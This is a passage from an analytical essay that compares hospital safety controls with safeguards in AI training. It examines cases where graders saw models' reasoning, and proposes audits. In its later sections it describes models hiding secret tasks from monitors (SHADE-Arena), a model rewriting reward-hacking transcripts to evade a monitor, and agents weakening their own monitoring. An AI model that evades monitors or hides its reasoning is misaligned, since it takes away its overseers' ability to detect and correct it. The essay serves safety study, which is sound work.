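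Almost half the units, 48 of the 103, supplied no figures from before the programme, but this matters little because infection rates fell at least as much in the units with complete records. A bigger problem is that it is hard to tell what the checklist contributed, because each unit also appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, put all the supplies on one cart and received regular reports of its infection rate. Staff also stopped any colleague who was not following the precautions, except in emergencies. At the start, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included the antiseptic chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Six weeks after a letter to their chief executives, 43 stocked it on the carts. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having chlorhexidine within reach.

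Pronovost and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of these measures, and they could not afford observers to see whether doctors followed the precautions. The study also never recorded how often anyone completed the checklist, which is often credited with Michigan's success.

A programme in 223 English intensive care units then tried to repeat the result. Bion, Richardson and Hibbert (2013) reported in *'Matching Michigan'* that infections fell substantially. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60 per cent fall in adult units, although units varied a great deal in how they detected and reported infections. The final rate in adult units was 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's.

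The English units joined in four groups at different times, and infections fell just as fast in the units still waiting to join. They also fell just as fast among patients infected outside intensive care, where the programme did not operate. Bion and colleagues concluded that most of the change was probably part of a wider improvement. In a simple before-and-after study, the programme would have looked like a success. A similar doubt applies to any programme judged only by its own trend, such as the one in 192 Spanish units that *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections* credits with halving the risk in 18 months.

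The English result is compatible with a real improvement in Michigan. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, cite a later randomised trial, outside Michigan, in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. They also spent about 910 hours observing English units and found circumstances very different from Michigan's. The government had been promoting nearly the same precautions since 2007, so the waiting units were already working on the problem. The English result therefore measured the effect of adding a new programme to an earlier campaign.

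English staff also responded to the programme differently from staff in Michigan. Michigan's units had frequent calls and met every six months, while English units met for two training events and then mostly ignored the teleconferences. Many English doctors and nurses associated the programme with harsh government targets, and one consultant complained that "it was dumped on top of us from above". Of the 17 participating units that Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited, one transformed its practice, five stepped up existing efforts and 11 changed little.

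### The twentieth run of the week

No experiment has tested each condition for a successful checklist separately, but the studies with better results shared several. Staff had often been skipping steps known to work, which left room to improve. Local leaders introduced the list and trained people to use it. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original eight-hospital study, every study with a comparably large effect had either trained teams extensively or used a much longer checklist covering the whole hospital stay. Several people went through the list together at a natural break in the work. In Michigan, staff could also stop a colleague who skipped a step, and they regularly saw whether infections were falling.

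An AI laboratory can easily meet some of these conditions. It can write a short list of steps, explain the reason for each and make the safe settings as easy to reach as the disinfectant on Michigan's carts. A respected colleague can introduce the list, which researchers are likely to accept more readily than an order from the compliance department.

However, the researcher is probably working alone, with nobody to read the items aloud or object if one is skipped. A laboratory could assign a second person to every launch. At five minutes each, 5,000 runs a year would take about 417 hours of that person's time, which a large company could easily spare. Keeping people attentive is harder. If a safeguard is missing from one run in 1,000, a researcher who launches 20 runs a week will encounter a missing safeguard about once every 50 weeks. With a list as long as the surgical one, the researcher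 would tick 19,000 boxes for each missing safeguard. A second person who confirms other people's launches all day would soon be just as bored.

AI researchers also get little feedback on whether their checklists are working. A hospital can count infections each month and tell staff whether their effort is working, but a training run without monitoring may look exactly like one with it. The laboratory would have to look for missed steps and report them to researchers, and it could not rely on completed checklists to find them.

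Even a successful checklist might not improve compliance enough. In the eight hospitals, the share of patients who received all six steps rose from about a third to more than half. That was a substantial improvement, but it is still far below the reliability that isolation requires. If a laboratory expects five misses in 5,000 independent runs, a checklist that halved the miss rate would still leave about a 92 per cent chance of at least one miss.

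The conditions fit better when a launch is rare and important. A flagship run already involves several people, is too expensive to start casually, and suffers little from a ten-minute delay. The conditions also fit the approval of a template that researchers will copy for hundreds of smaller runs. Two or three people with authority to hold the template back could review it together, more carefully than anyone could review each copy. Their approval would cover only the version they had read, so the team would need to stop for another review whenever somebody changed it.

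## Studies of automated warnings, hard stops and safer equipment

A checklist depends on someone remembering to use it and checking carefully each time. Software can provide the reminder, and some equipment carries out the precaution itself. Hospitals have tried both, including on-screen warnings that a doctor can dismiss with a click and needles that cover their own points. A control that requires less of its user should have fewer ways to fail. The hospital studies give this idea some support, but they also found that strict controls can delay treatment and that staff work around them.

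### Warnings that doctors dismiss

When a doctor prescribes by computer, the software can compare the order with the patient's record and warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. This is an automated check, because the doctor can either change the order or override the warning.

In 2003 doctors at a Rotterdam hospital complained that their new prescribing system produced too many useless warnings, and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. The project's leader began to study the problem. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) includes a 2006 review, written with colleagues, of 17 publications on such warnings. Clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of most kinds of warning, but only about a quarter of those about serious overdoses. In one study the override rate rose from about 50 to 75 per cent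 over five years.

Later figures are similar. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 drug interaction warnings.

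Overriding a warning can be the right decision. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy warnings were usually appropriate, while the share judged appropriate for drug interaction warnings ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. Van der Sijs found three studies that measured harm, which followed 2.3 to 6 per cent of overrides. Two of them also measured preventable harm, which followed 0.8 per cent of overrides in one study and none in the other.

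Warnings can do some good even if doctors dismiss most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. If doctors heed one warning in ten and it is the right one, patients benefit. An AI developer could accept that rate of compliance for record-keeping, but not for isolation.

### How false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

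Van der Sijs describes alert fatigue as a mental state in which people have spent so much time and energy on warnings that they ignore even important ones. In two studies in the review, 36.5 and 39 per cent of warnings were false positives, for example because the patient's record was out of date. Many other warnings are correct but useless. In one study, reviewers agreed with 95.6 per cent of doctors' decisions to override valid warnings.

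Reading a useless warning takes a doctor a few seconds, while dismissing it unread takes almost no time. After enough useless warnings, dismissal becomes a habit. True warnings appear in the same window with the same button, so the doctor may dismiss those too. In a British survey, 22 per cent of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction warnings without checking them. Poly and colleagues found that one of the most common reasons for overriding was that the patient had tolerated the drug before. That reasoning is often sensible, but relying on past experience also led people in the experiments on decisions from experience to underrate rare losses.

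The same thing could happen with training runs even if the check were fairly accurate. Suppose a program examines 5,000 runs, five of which lack a safeguard. If it flags all five and 2 per cent of the sound runs, researchers would receive about 100 false warnings and five true ones. If the warnings arrived in random order, there would be about an even chance of seeing at least 14 false ones before the first true one. For half the warnings to be true, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about one in every 1,000 sound runs.

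Rewording the warnings may not help. When van der Sijs's hospital added the seriousness of each warning to its text, doctors were better informed but overrode more warnings. Switching warnings off safely is also difficult. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked doctors and pharmacists which of 24 frequently overridden warnings the hospital could safely turn off for everyone. The researchers found few opportunities to do so, and some of the reasons people gave for turning a warning off were doubtful on safety grounds.

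### A prescribing alert that blocked the order

If people dismiss warnings, a hospital can make them impossible to dismiss. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried this for prescriptions that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes patients taking warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

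*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which began in August 2006 at two hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners either to the existing phone calls or to a new alert that blocked the second drug. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still get the order through by a deliberately inconvenient method, usually phoning the pharmacy. They could also enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, but they did so only seven times.

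The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians did not reorder within that time after 57 per cent of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent of the 148 occasions in the other group when the alert would have appeared. After adjustment for clinician type and repeated alerts to the same person, the alert cut the odds of reordering by 88 per cent.

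That is a large effect for one software change, but clinicians still reordered after more than 40% of alerts. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. The 194 alerts involved only 55 clinicians and 52 patients, so the sample was smaller than it looks. Because the comparison group got a phone call, the trial cannot show how much better a block is than an ordinary on-screen warning.

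The researchers also checked each month for patients whom the alert might have harmed, and found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who was meant to get it as a precaution against infection never did. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because board members were so sure the alert would work that they did not want to withhold it from the other group.

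Four delays among 52 patients is a high rate, about one in 13. The researchers did not establish how much bleeding the alert prevented, so it is still unknown whether it did more good than harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions another alert, meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery, that was followed by a rise in wound infections.

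The case against hard stops is weaker for launching a training run than for prescribing a drug. A patient whose warfarin is delayed may be in danger within days, whereas a researcher whose experiment is blocked loses some time and the use of a few chips. Pausing a flagship run would idle tens of thousands of chips, so automatic pausing is a harder decision than refusing a launch.

### Barcodes on the doorjamb

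Barcode scanning is meant to prevent mistakes when a nurse gives a medicine. The nurse scans the packet and then the patient's wristband, and the system sounds an alarm or displays a warning if the two do not match. The nurse can override the alert by recording a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround. Seven left out a step, such as scanning the patient, and one put the steps in the wrong order, such as recording a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven replaced a step with an unauthorised one. Nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts and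 belt rings, and scanned those. When a dose came in several packets, some nurses scanned one packet several times.

Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes of workarounds. Batteries died, and some computer carts were too big to fit through the door of the patient's room, so a nurse at the bedside could not see warnings on the screen in the corridor. Some wristbands were chewed or soaked. Some medicine barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. Other causes came from reasonable concern for the patient, since scanning a wristband can mean waking someone. The researchers found no malicious workarounds. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a recent review of similar studies, still lists unreadable barcodes, interruptions and a poor fit with nurses' work among the obstacles.

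In the month of records studied, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of medicines and 4.2 per cent of patient identifications. These figures do not measure how common workarounds were, because a nurse who scans a copied barcode on the doorjamb leaves no override in the record. An AI developer would have the same problem if researchers learned to satisfy a launch check with a dummy setting, because the check's log would show full compliance.

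The scanners were nevertheless useful. Over a later year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 mismatch warnings apparently led nurses to change the medicine or the patient, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans. That is an average of about 2,000 changes a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in the month that Koppel and colleagues analysed. Nurses therefore had good reason to expect any given scanner problem to be a nuisance.

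Koppel and colleagues concluded that, with rare exceptions, following the policy should be easier than working around it. They preferred coaching to punishment and thought that more rules might not help. Erev's experiments with small, immediate fines suggest that punishment can work, but the students in those experiments could always obey. Fines would not help a nurse who cannot scan because the scanner's battery is flat.

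### Needles that cover their own points

Healthcare workers who prick themselves with a used needle can catch hepatitis or HIV from the patient. Safer devices cover or retract the needle after use. Some only work if the worker presses or slides something, while others, called passive devices, work automatically.

A US law signed in November 2000 required employers to provide safer needle devices and to involve front-line staff in choosing them. *Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act* (Phillips, Conaway and Jagger, 2012) examined 23,908 injuries at 85 hospitals between 1995 and 2005. The injury rate had been rising before the law. It fell by about 38 per cent in 2001, when the law took effect, and stayed well below its earlier level through 2005.

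The study had no comparison group, and the law did more than require safer needles. Employers also had to review their safety plans every year and keep detailed logs of injuries, and inspectors issued more citations. However, hospitals switched rapidly to safer devices at the same time, and *Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings Versus Nonsurgical Settings*, by Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, provides a rough comparison. The law covered operating theatres too, but surgical teams had paid little attention to the requirement for safer devices, and their injuries increased. Surgery differs from ward work in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that passing the law was not enough where people kept using the old equipment.

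At an Italian hospital that gradually adopted passive safety devices, injuries among day-shift nurses fell by about 21 per cent a year from 2007 to 2016, according to *Time Trends of Percutaneous Injuries in Hospital Nurses*. Injuries among night-shift nurses fell at a similar rate until 2012, then rose by 13.5 per cent a year. By 2016 the night shift had become much younger and less experienced than the day shift, so staffing may have undone some of the devices' benefit.

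*Circumstances of Percutaneous Sharps Injuries in German Healthcare Workers* (Dulon, Stranzinger and colleagues, 2026) found that annual reports of injuries had barely changed 20 years after European legislation. About a third of the injuries involved a device with a safety mechanism, so these devices do not prevent every injury. It is hard to judge how much they reduce the risk without knowing how many of them hospitals used. If nine in ten needles had the mechanism and caused only a third of the injuries, they would be far safer than the rest.

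The nearest equivalent in AI training is a standard launch system that automatically puts every run in a sandbox, so researchers don't have to remember a step or read a warning. But just as the American hospitals had to get people to stop using the old equipment, the developer has to get researchers to stop accessing the chips any other way.

### Checking less because the machine checks

When an automated control is reliable, people may monitor its task less closely, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. This suggests that complacency depends partly on where busy people direct their attention, so telling them to be more careful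 may achieve little if they stay as busy.

Koppel and colleagues saw the same thing on the wards. Hospital rules required nurses to read a medicine's label before scanning it, but some relied on the scanner's alarm to catch any mistake. Van der Sijs suggests that doctors may override a warning because they trust a pharmacist to check the order, even in a hospital where no pharmacist checks orders.

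In a hypothetical case, a reviewer finds 80 per cent of the faults in new RL environments. The developer then adds an automated check that finds 90 per cent of the faults it can recognise and none of the others. The reviewer relaxes and now finds only 40 per cent of faults of both kinds. If the reviewer and the check work independently, the share of recognisable faults that are missed falls from 20 to 6 per cent, but the share of other faults that are missed rises from 20 to 60 per cent. Adding the check would increase the total number of missed faults if more than about 26 per cent of all faults were of a kind it could not recognise.

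This is a small worry for isolation, where a program can test for a connection and a human check adds little, but it is serious for environment review, where a program may find a broken test file and miss a clever way to cheat. A developer could reduce the danger by telling reviewers exactly what the software has checked and asking them to focus on the rest. It could also plant a few known faults each month to see whether reviewers still find them.

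### Exceptions that are quick, recorded and temporary

The delays in Pennsylvania and the barcodes on the doorjambs were both related to how hard it was to make an official exception to the rule. The text of the Pennsylvania alert included only the call to the pharmacy, not the quicker route through the alert window. A better exception process might have prevented some of the delays, but the trial did not test one.

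Van der Sijs's review gathers suggestions for such a process. Doctors should be able to record an exception easily, so that the same warning does not return for the same patient. The software should ask for a reason, so that the doctor thinks again and the system's maintainers learn which warnings are failing. Users who handle a type of warning well might be allowed to silence it temporarily. Warnings about fatal drug combinations should remain hard to override. These ideas come largely from surveys and interviews with users, not from trials comparing exception processes.

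The barcode study provides some evidence that recording the reasons for overrides is worthwhile. The override records included many equipment failures, and one hospital system replaced the batteries in all its machines after repeated battery problems. But for 24,620 of the 31,772 medicine overrides, the only reason recorded was that the barcode would not scan, which doesn't show whether the fault lay in the barcode, the scanner or something else. A form for training runs should therefore offer specific reasons to choose from and attach the run's settings automatically, because a tired researcher will not type them in.

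The time limit matters because an exception written into a template would pass to every run copied from it. If the exception applies only to one named run and expires when that run ends, the hard stop would still apply to any copy. Renewals can still become routine, as they did with NASA's O-rings, so someone has to count them.

The developer can also judge from the number of exceptions whether the stop is in the right place. At 5,000 runs a year and ten minutes per request, considering exceptions would take a colleague about eight hours a year if one launch in 100 needed one, and nearly 280 hours if one in three did. With that many requests, the colleague would probably start to approve them unread. The approver would then have the alert fatigue that the researcher had before, and the developer would do better to change the rule.

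### From hospital wards to launch systems

Hospital software often cannot determine whether two drugs are too dangerous for a particular patient, because the answer depends on the illness, the alternatives and how closely staff will watch for trouble, and the record may be wrong about all three. A program can, however, test whether a sandbox can reach the internet, so a launch system can block runs that lack isolation with far fewer false alarms than a prescribing system produces. The override rates of 90 per cent or more for hospital warnings are therefore a poor guide to how often staff would override such a block. They are more relevant to checks that involve judgement, such as a monitor that flags suspicious behaviour.

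AI researchers have more power over their controls than nurses, who can copy a barcode but cannot rewrite the scanner's software. A researcher may be able to edit the launch code or start the job on another group of machines. But a developer can place the control where researchers cannot edit it, such as in the system that assigns chips to jobs, while no hospital has an equivalent point through which every dose must pass.

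None of the hospital controls came close to the reliability that isolation needs. However, people could bypass the Pennsylvania alert, and they still had to handle the safer needles. A block that people can't bypass might be far more reliable, but developers could establish that only by measuring it on their own systems.

Developers are in a good position to compare dismissible warnings with hard stops directly, which the Pennsylvania trial did not do. A laboratory could randomly assign half its teams to each, using a low-stakes safeguard such as record-keeping, and count missing records, delayed runs and workarounds.

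## Lapses AI developers have reported in their training runs

Most of the evidence so far comes from hospitals and biological laboratories, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also described a per-run safeguard failing in their own training. Both discovered that reward functions had received models' chains of thought as input, which the companies had meant to prevent. Anthropic's largest error affected three models before the company reported it. OpenAI found its error by searching completed runs.

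### Claude Opus 4 and an unclear policy

Anthropic's first case was a misunderstanding about the rule. In a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that training had put some pressure on what Opus 4 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrote in their reasoning. This probably discouraged both models from revealing harmful information there. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, though it had moved away from the practice for two newer models to rely more on their reasoning.

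Staff had misunderstood one another on the subject, which became clear only when METR asked about it while reviewing the report. METR also made recommendations about tracking incidents. A check at launch would not have helped, because someone has to set the rule before a program or a colleague can test for it.

That December, Anthropic (2025) revised its description of a later model, Opus 4.5, to clarify that its practice was still not to train on the chain of thought, so any later breach would clearly be an error.

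### Two errors in the training code

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports the next breach. A technical error let the reward function take the chain of thought into account in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes (Anthropic's term for the model's attempts at tasks). In all the affected episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number of them came late in training. This makes the error more worrying than its size suggests, because developers particularly want to read a model's honest reasoning about misuse, and when a habit is learned late, less training remains that might undo it.

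In April Anthropic reported a much larger error. Some of the environments that trained Mythos Preview had let the reward code read the chain of thought, which affected about 8 per cent of attempts. The faulty environments covered operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gave no percentage for either. The larger error had therefore already affected the same model when Anthropic described the small one in February.

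In February, a few days after the system card came out, Anthropic wrote in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 that it did not directly reward models during training for making their reasoning look a particular way. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, it wrote that it did not "generally" do so. The February statement described how Anthropic meant to train its models, which differed from what its code had done.

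In these errors, a fault in the code breached the barrier, and apparently nothing obvious in the runs revealed it. They seem closer to the failure at Dugway, where batch after batch of live anthrax looked dead until somebody ran a better test, than to the gradual lapses that Rasmussen and Snook described. There is no sign that staff grew tired of a check they had once carried out.

Anthropic has not published a detailed account of the cause. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), a critique from the safety organisation Redwood Research, includes a guess that its author labels wild speculation. The guess is that many groups at Anthropic were building RL environments in parallel, any of them could have made the mistake, and nobody was responsible for making sure that none had. Alternatively, the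 faulty environments may have shared code, since Anthropic describes a single technical error confined to three areas. One repair would correct a shared fault, but if separate groups made separate mistakes, Anthropic would need a check that every environment must pass.

### How grading the reasoning makes it less informative

A grader that penalises admissions of cheating can teach a model to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose a model cheats in the same way on two attempts at a task but admits it in its reasoning on only one. A grader that sees only the finished work gives both attempts the same score, but one that also sees the reasoning may give the attempt with no admission a higher score.

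The danger of exposing a model's reasoning to a grader depends on the grader. A short program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total does not use the reasoning, so receiving it changes nothing. A grading model that judges the quality of an attempt might react to an admission of cheating even if nobody told it to. Anthropic says the exposed reasoning sometimes went to preference models, which are grading models trained to predict which answers people would prefer, but it did not publish how often. The reasoning may therefore have influenced the score in far fewer than 8 per cent of attempts.

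The pressure probably does not affect all reasoning equally. Redwood Research expects it to change what a model tends to mention more than it improves the model's ability to think without writing. A model that needs 20 written steps to plan something would still have to write them, but it could leave out a passing thought about its motives. The chain of thought would then remain fairly useful for catching complicated schemes but become less useful for learning why a model did something simple.

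An experiment on a different safeguard suggests how repeated attempts can defeat a monitor. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one try, the model lowered the detection rates, but the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough to treat it as a severe problem. With up to 50 tries and access to the monitor's explanations, the model got about 40 per cent of the kinds of cheating below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train models against this monitor. But a reward function that has access to the model's reasoning similarly gives the model many attempts, with a score after each.

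### Tests of the affected models

Anthropic has tested whether its models hide information in their reasoning. For the Opus 4.6 system card, researchers took the reasoning from 11,000 mathematics attempts and trained one version of the model on the original text and another on a paraphrase. If the model had been hiding useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, the paraphrase would have erased most of it and the second version should have done worse, but the two did about equally well. This is good evidence against a hidden code, at least in mathematics. The experiment did not test whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning, which is what exposure to a grader would encourage.

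The SHADE-Arena test gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful secret one, and the model has to complete both without making a monitor suspicious. According to Anthropic, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the secret task in its reasoning. Opus 4.5 mentioned it 74 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 mentioned it 26 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview completed the secret task undetected about 3.8 per cent of the time even while writing a long chain of thought, which earlier models almost never did.

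A model that had learned not to reveal things to a grader might produce results like these, but the trend has other possible explanations. More capable models may be better at keeping secrets. Anthropic also points out that Opus 4.6 learned from the transcripts of earlier models and sometimes writes text resembling its reasoning in its answers, which graders are supposed to score. Opus 4 does not fit any simple explanation, because its training had put pressure on its reasoning and it still gave itself away. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's training has made its models less open in their reasoning, but does not think these accidents are the main reason.

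Anthropic could get a clearer answer by repeating part of the training without the error and comparing the two models. That would be expensive for a model as large as Mythos Preview, though a smaller version of the experiment might be affordable.

### Two judgements of Anthropic's errors

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from Mythos Preview was very low, though higher than for its earlier models. It acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at this model's level of capability, but wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

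Redwood Research considers the processes inadequate already, mainly because the problem came back. It thinks Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding the small error. It also worries that when developers use safety tests to decide whether to continue building more powerful systems, an unnoticed training error can make a model look safer than it is. As developers hand more of the work to AI systems, which tend to do well at whatever somebody might check, mistakes that nobody checks for should become more common. Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a process for catching most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks' work.

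That estimate may be too low, since it comes from people who have not seen Anthropic's systems and who already knew what to look for. But even ten times that cost would be small for a company training models of this size.

Redwood and Anthropic disagree less than Redwood's title suggests. Redwood accepts that the affected models were not very dangerous, and Anthropic accepts that the same standard would not be good enough for stronger ones. Redwood also concedes that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview depends little on the chain of thought, so the company may have taken more care with the safeguards it relies on. They therefore disagree partly about whether a lapse in a low-priority safeguard predicts lapses in more important ones. Anthropic has admitted errors in monitoring and security, which is some reason to think it might. Anthropic's own verdict applies only to models at this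 level of capability, so the company has to reach a new one for each stronger model.

### OpenAI's search of its past runs

In the same critique, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently not putting this kind of pressure on its models' reasoning. OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a lapse at OpenAI. Redwood wrote the review after OpenAI shared an early draft of its own account. OpenAI had built an automated system to detect training on the chain of thought. When it scanned earlier runs with this system, it found that grading models had been reading the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. One of these was GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

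OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had little effect. Its graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning. A measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also described experiments in which various amounts of training on the reasoning did not change several features of that reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected attempts than the training of any released model had.

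Redwood Research mostly agreed, and says that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It is still concerned about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect. For example, if two graders that never see the reasoning disagree 3 per cent of the time because their instructions differ slightly, comparing graders would not reveal that access to the reasoning changed 1 per cent of scores. A small effect can still add up over a large run. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A change in 1 per cent of the affected scores would then have influenced the training on about 1.5 billion tokens.

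The more specific worry is about rare admissions. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. That would be only about 15 in every million attempts overall. (Redwood's review gives 150, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the general measure would barely change. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

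Redwood estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the model learned to suppress something of this kind. Even then, it expects the model's reasoning would usually reveal a damaging action as the model carried it out. The greater harm would be losing early evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models trained on its outputs might also inherit the problem.

Redwood also warns developers against focusing too much on this one barrier. Learning from earlier models' transcripts, or training on a model's answers, might change its reasoning more than OpenAI's accident did. A developer that kept the barrier intact on every run would still need to test whether its models' reasoning was informative.

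OpenAI's search is the best evidence from these cases that an automated check can find a breach that people have missed, but it came too late for the models already trained. Redwood hopes the system will prevent a repeat, but that depends on when OpenAI uses it and what happens to a training run that fails the check.

### What an audit of 100 attempts would find

Redwood Research proposed a simpler check for Anthropic's error, in which a person reads exactly what the reward function received in 100 random attempts. If a share *f* of all attempts has the fault and the auditor draws *n* of them independently, the chance of missing it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 8 per cent of attempts faulty, an auditor who read 100 would expect to find eight faulty ones and would have about a 0.024 per cent chance (0.92^100) of finding none. A sample of 36 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

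The same audit would be much less useful for the other errors.

| Error | Share of attempts affected | Chance that 100 samples find it | Samples needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8 per cent | 99.98 per cent | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5 per cent | 78 per cent | About 200 |
| Small error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | About 30,000 |

The last row is slightly optimistic, since Anthropic put the share below 0.01 per cent. At two minutes per attempt, reading 100 attempts would take just over three hours, and reading 30,000 would take 1,000. If an audit of 100 finds nothing, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault affects less than about 3 per cent of attempts.

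A laboratory can find some rare faults with fewer samples by choosing where to look. If all the faulty attempts were in the last tenth of training, a fault affecting 0.01 per cent of the whole run would affect 0.1 per cent of that part, and about 3,000 samples from it would be enough. Redwood suggests examining especially influential stages, such as this one, more closely. The auditor could also sample a few attempts from every type of task. If the small error in Opus 4.6 exposed every request for a long report on misuse, a single sample of that type would have revealed it.

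The audit has to sample attempts rather than environments, because a laboratory may use some environments far more than others. Redwood describes the 8 per cent as a share of environments, whereas Anthropic's figure is a share of attempts. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 environments, and ten heavily used ones produce all the faulty attempts. An auditor who picks 100 environments at random has about a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten, even if those ten account for 8 per cent of the training.

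The auditor also has to recognise the fault. An auditor who overlooks it half the time would still have only about a 1.7 per cent chance of missing the Mythos Preview error after reading 100 attempts. But one who did not know that the grader should never receive the reasoning could read all 100 and report nothing wrong. Redwood thinks miscommunication may have remained a problem at Anthropic after Opus 4, so it says the laboratory would have to state the aim of keeping the reasoning from the grader clearly to the auditor.

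By the same calculation, if the large error was about as common in Opus 4.6 as in Mythos Preview, a random audit would almost certainly have found it long before the small one. Anthropic reported the small one first, so it probably found that error some other way.

An audit like this works best after training has started, because a laboratory may not have a representative sample of its environments before then. It might have caught the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in time to protect Mythos Preview. A program can also examine what the grader receives on every attempt, or test whether changing the reasoning changes the reward. People would still need to read a sample, because a program finds only the kinds of exposure its writers thought of.

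### What voluntary reports can show

Monitoring has had gaps too. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring its RL runs when their test began in July 2026. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to the runs of its most capable models. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work, according to Zorz (2026) in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

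Most of what outsiders know about these lapses comes from companies that chose to publish them or allow an outside review. Such accounts are fairly credible evidence that a failure happened, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing one. They show that a well-funded developer can break its own rule without noticing, and that the breach can affect several models.

The published reports do not show how common the problem is. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the share of attempts affected in particular models, but not how many runs they had examined or how many of those were sound. A developer that has reported nothing may have had no breaches or may never have looked for them. Outsiders can easily mistake a lack of reports for a lack of breaches, as Redwood's early praise for OpenAI shows. OpenAI's lower figure, 1.5 per cent against Anthropic's 8 per cent, does not mean it was the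 more careful company, because the two companies trained different models and may have searched in different ways.

Outside reviewers can reduce this uncertainty. METR's questions revealed the misunderstanding over Opus 4. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 risk report in March, Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that the larger error had affected the same model. Reviewers who depend on a company's documents and answers are unlikely to learn of a fault the company has not found. To find one, they would need to examine the runs directly.

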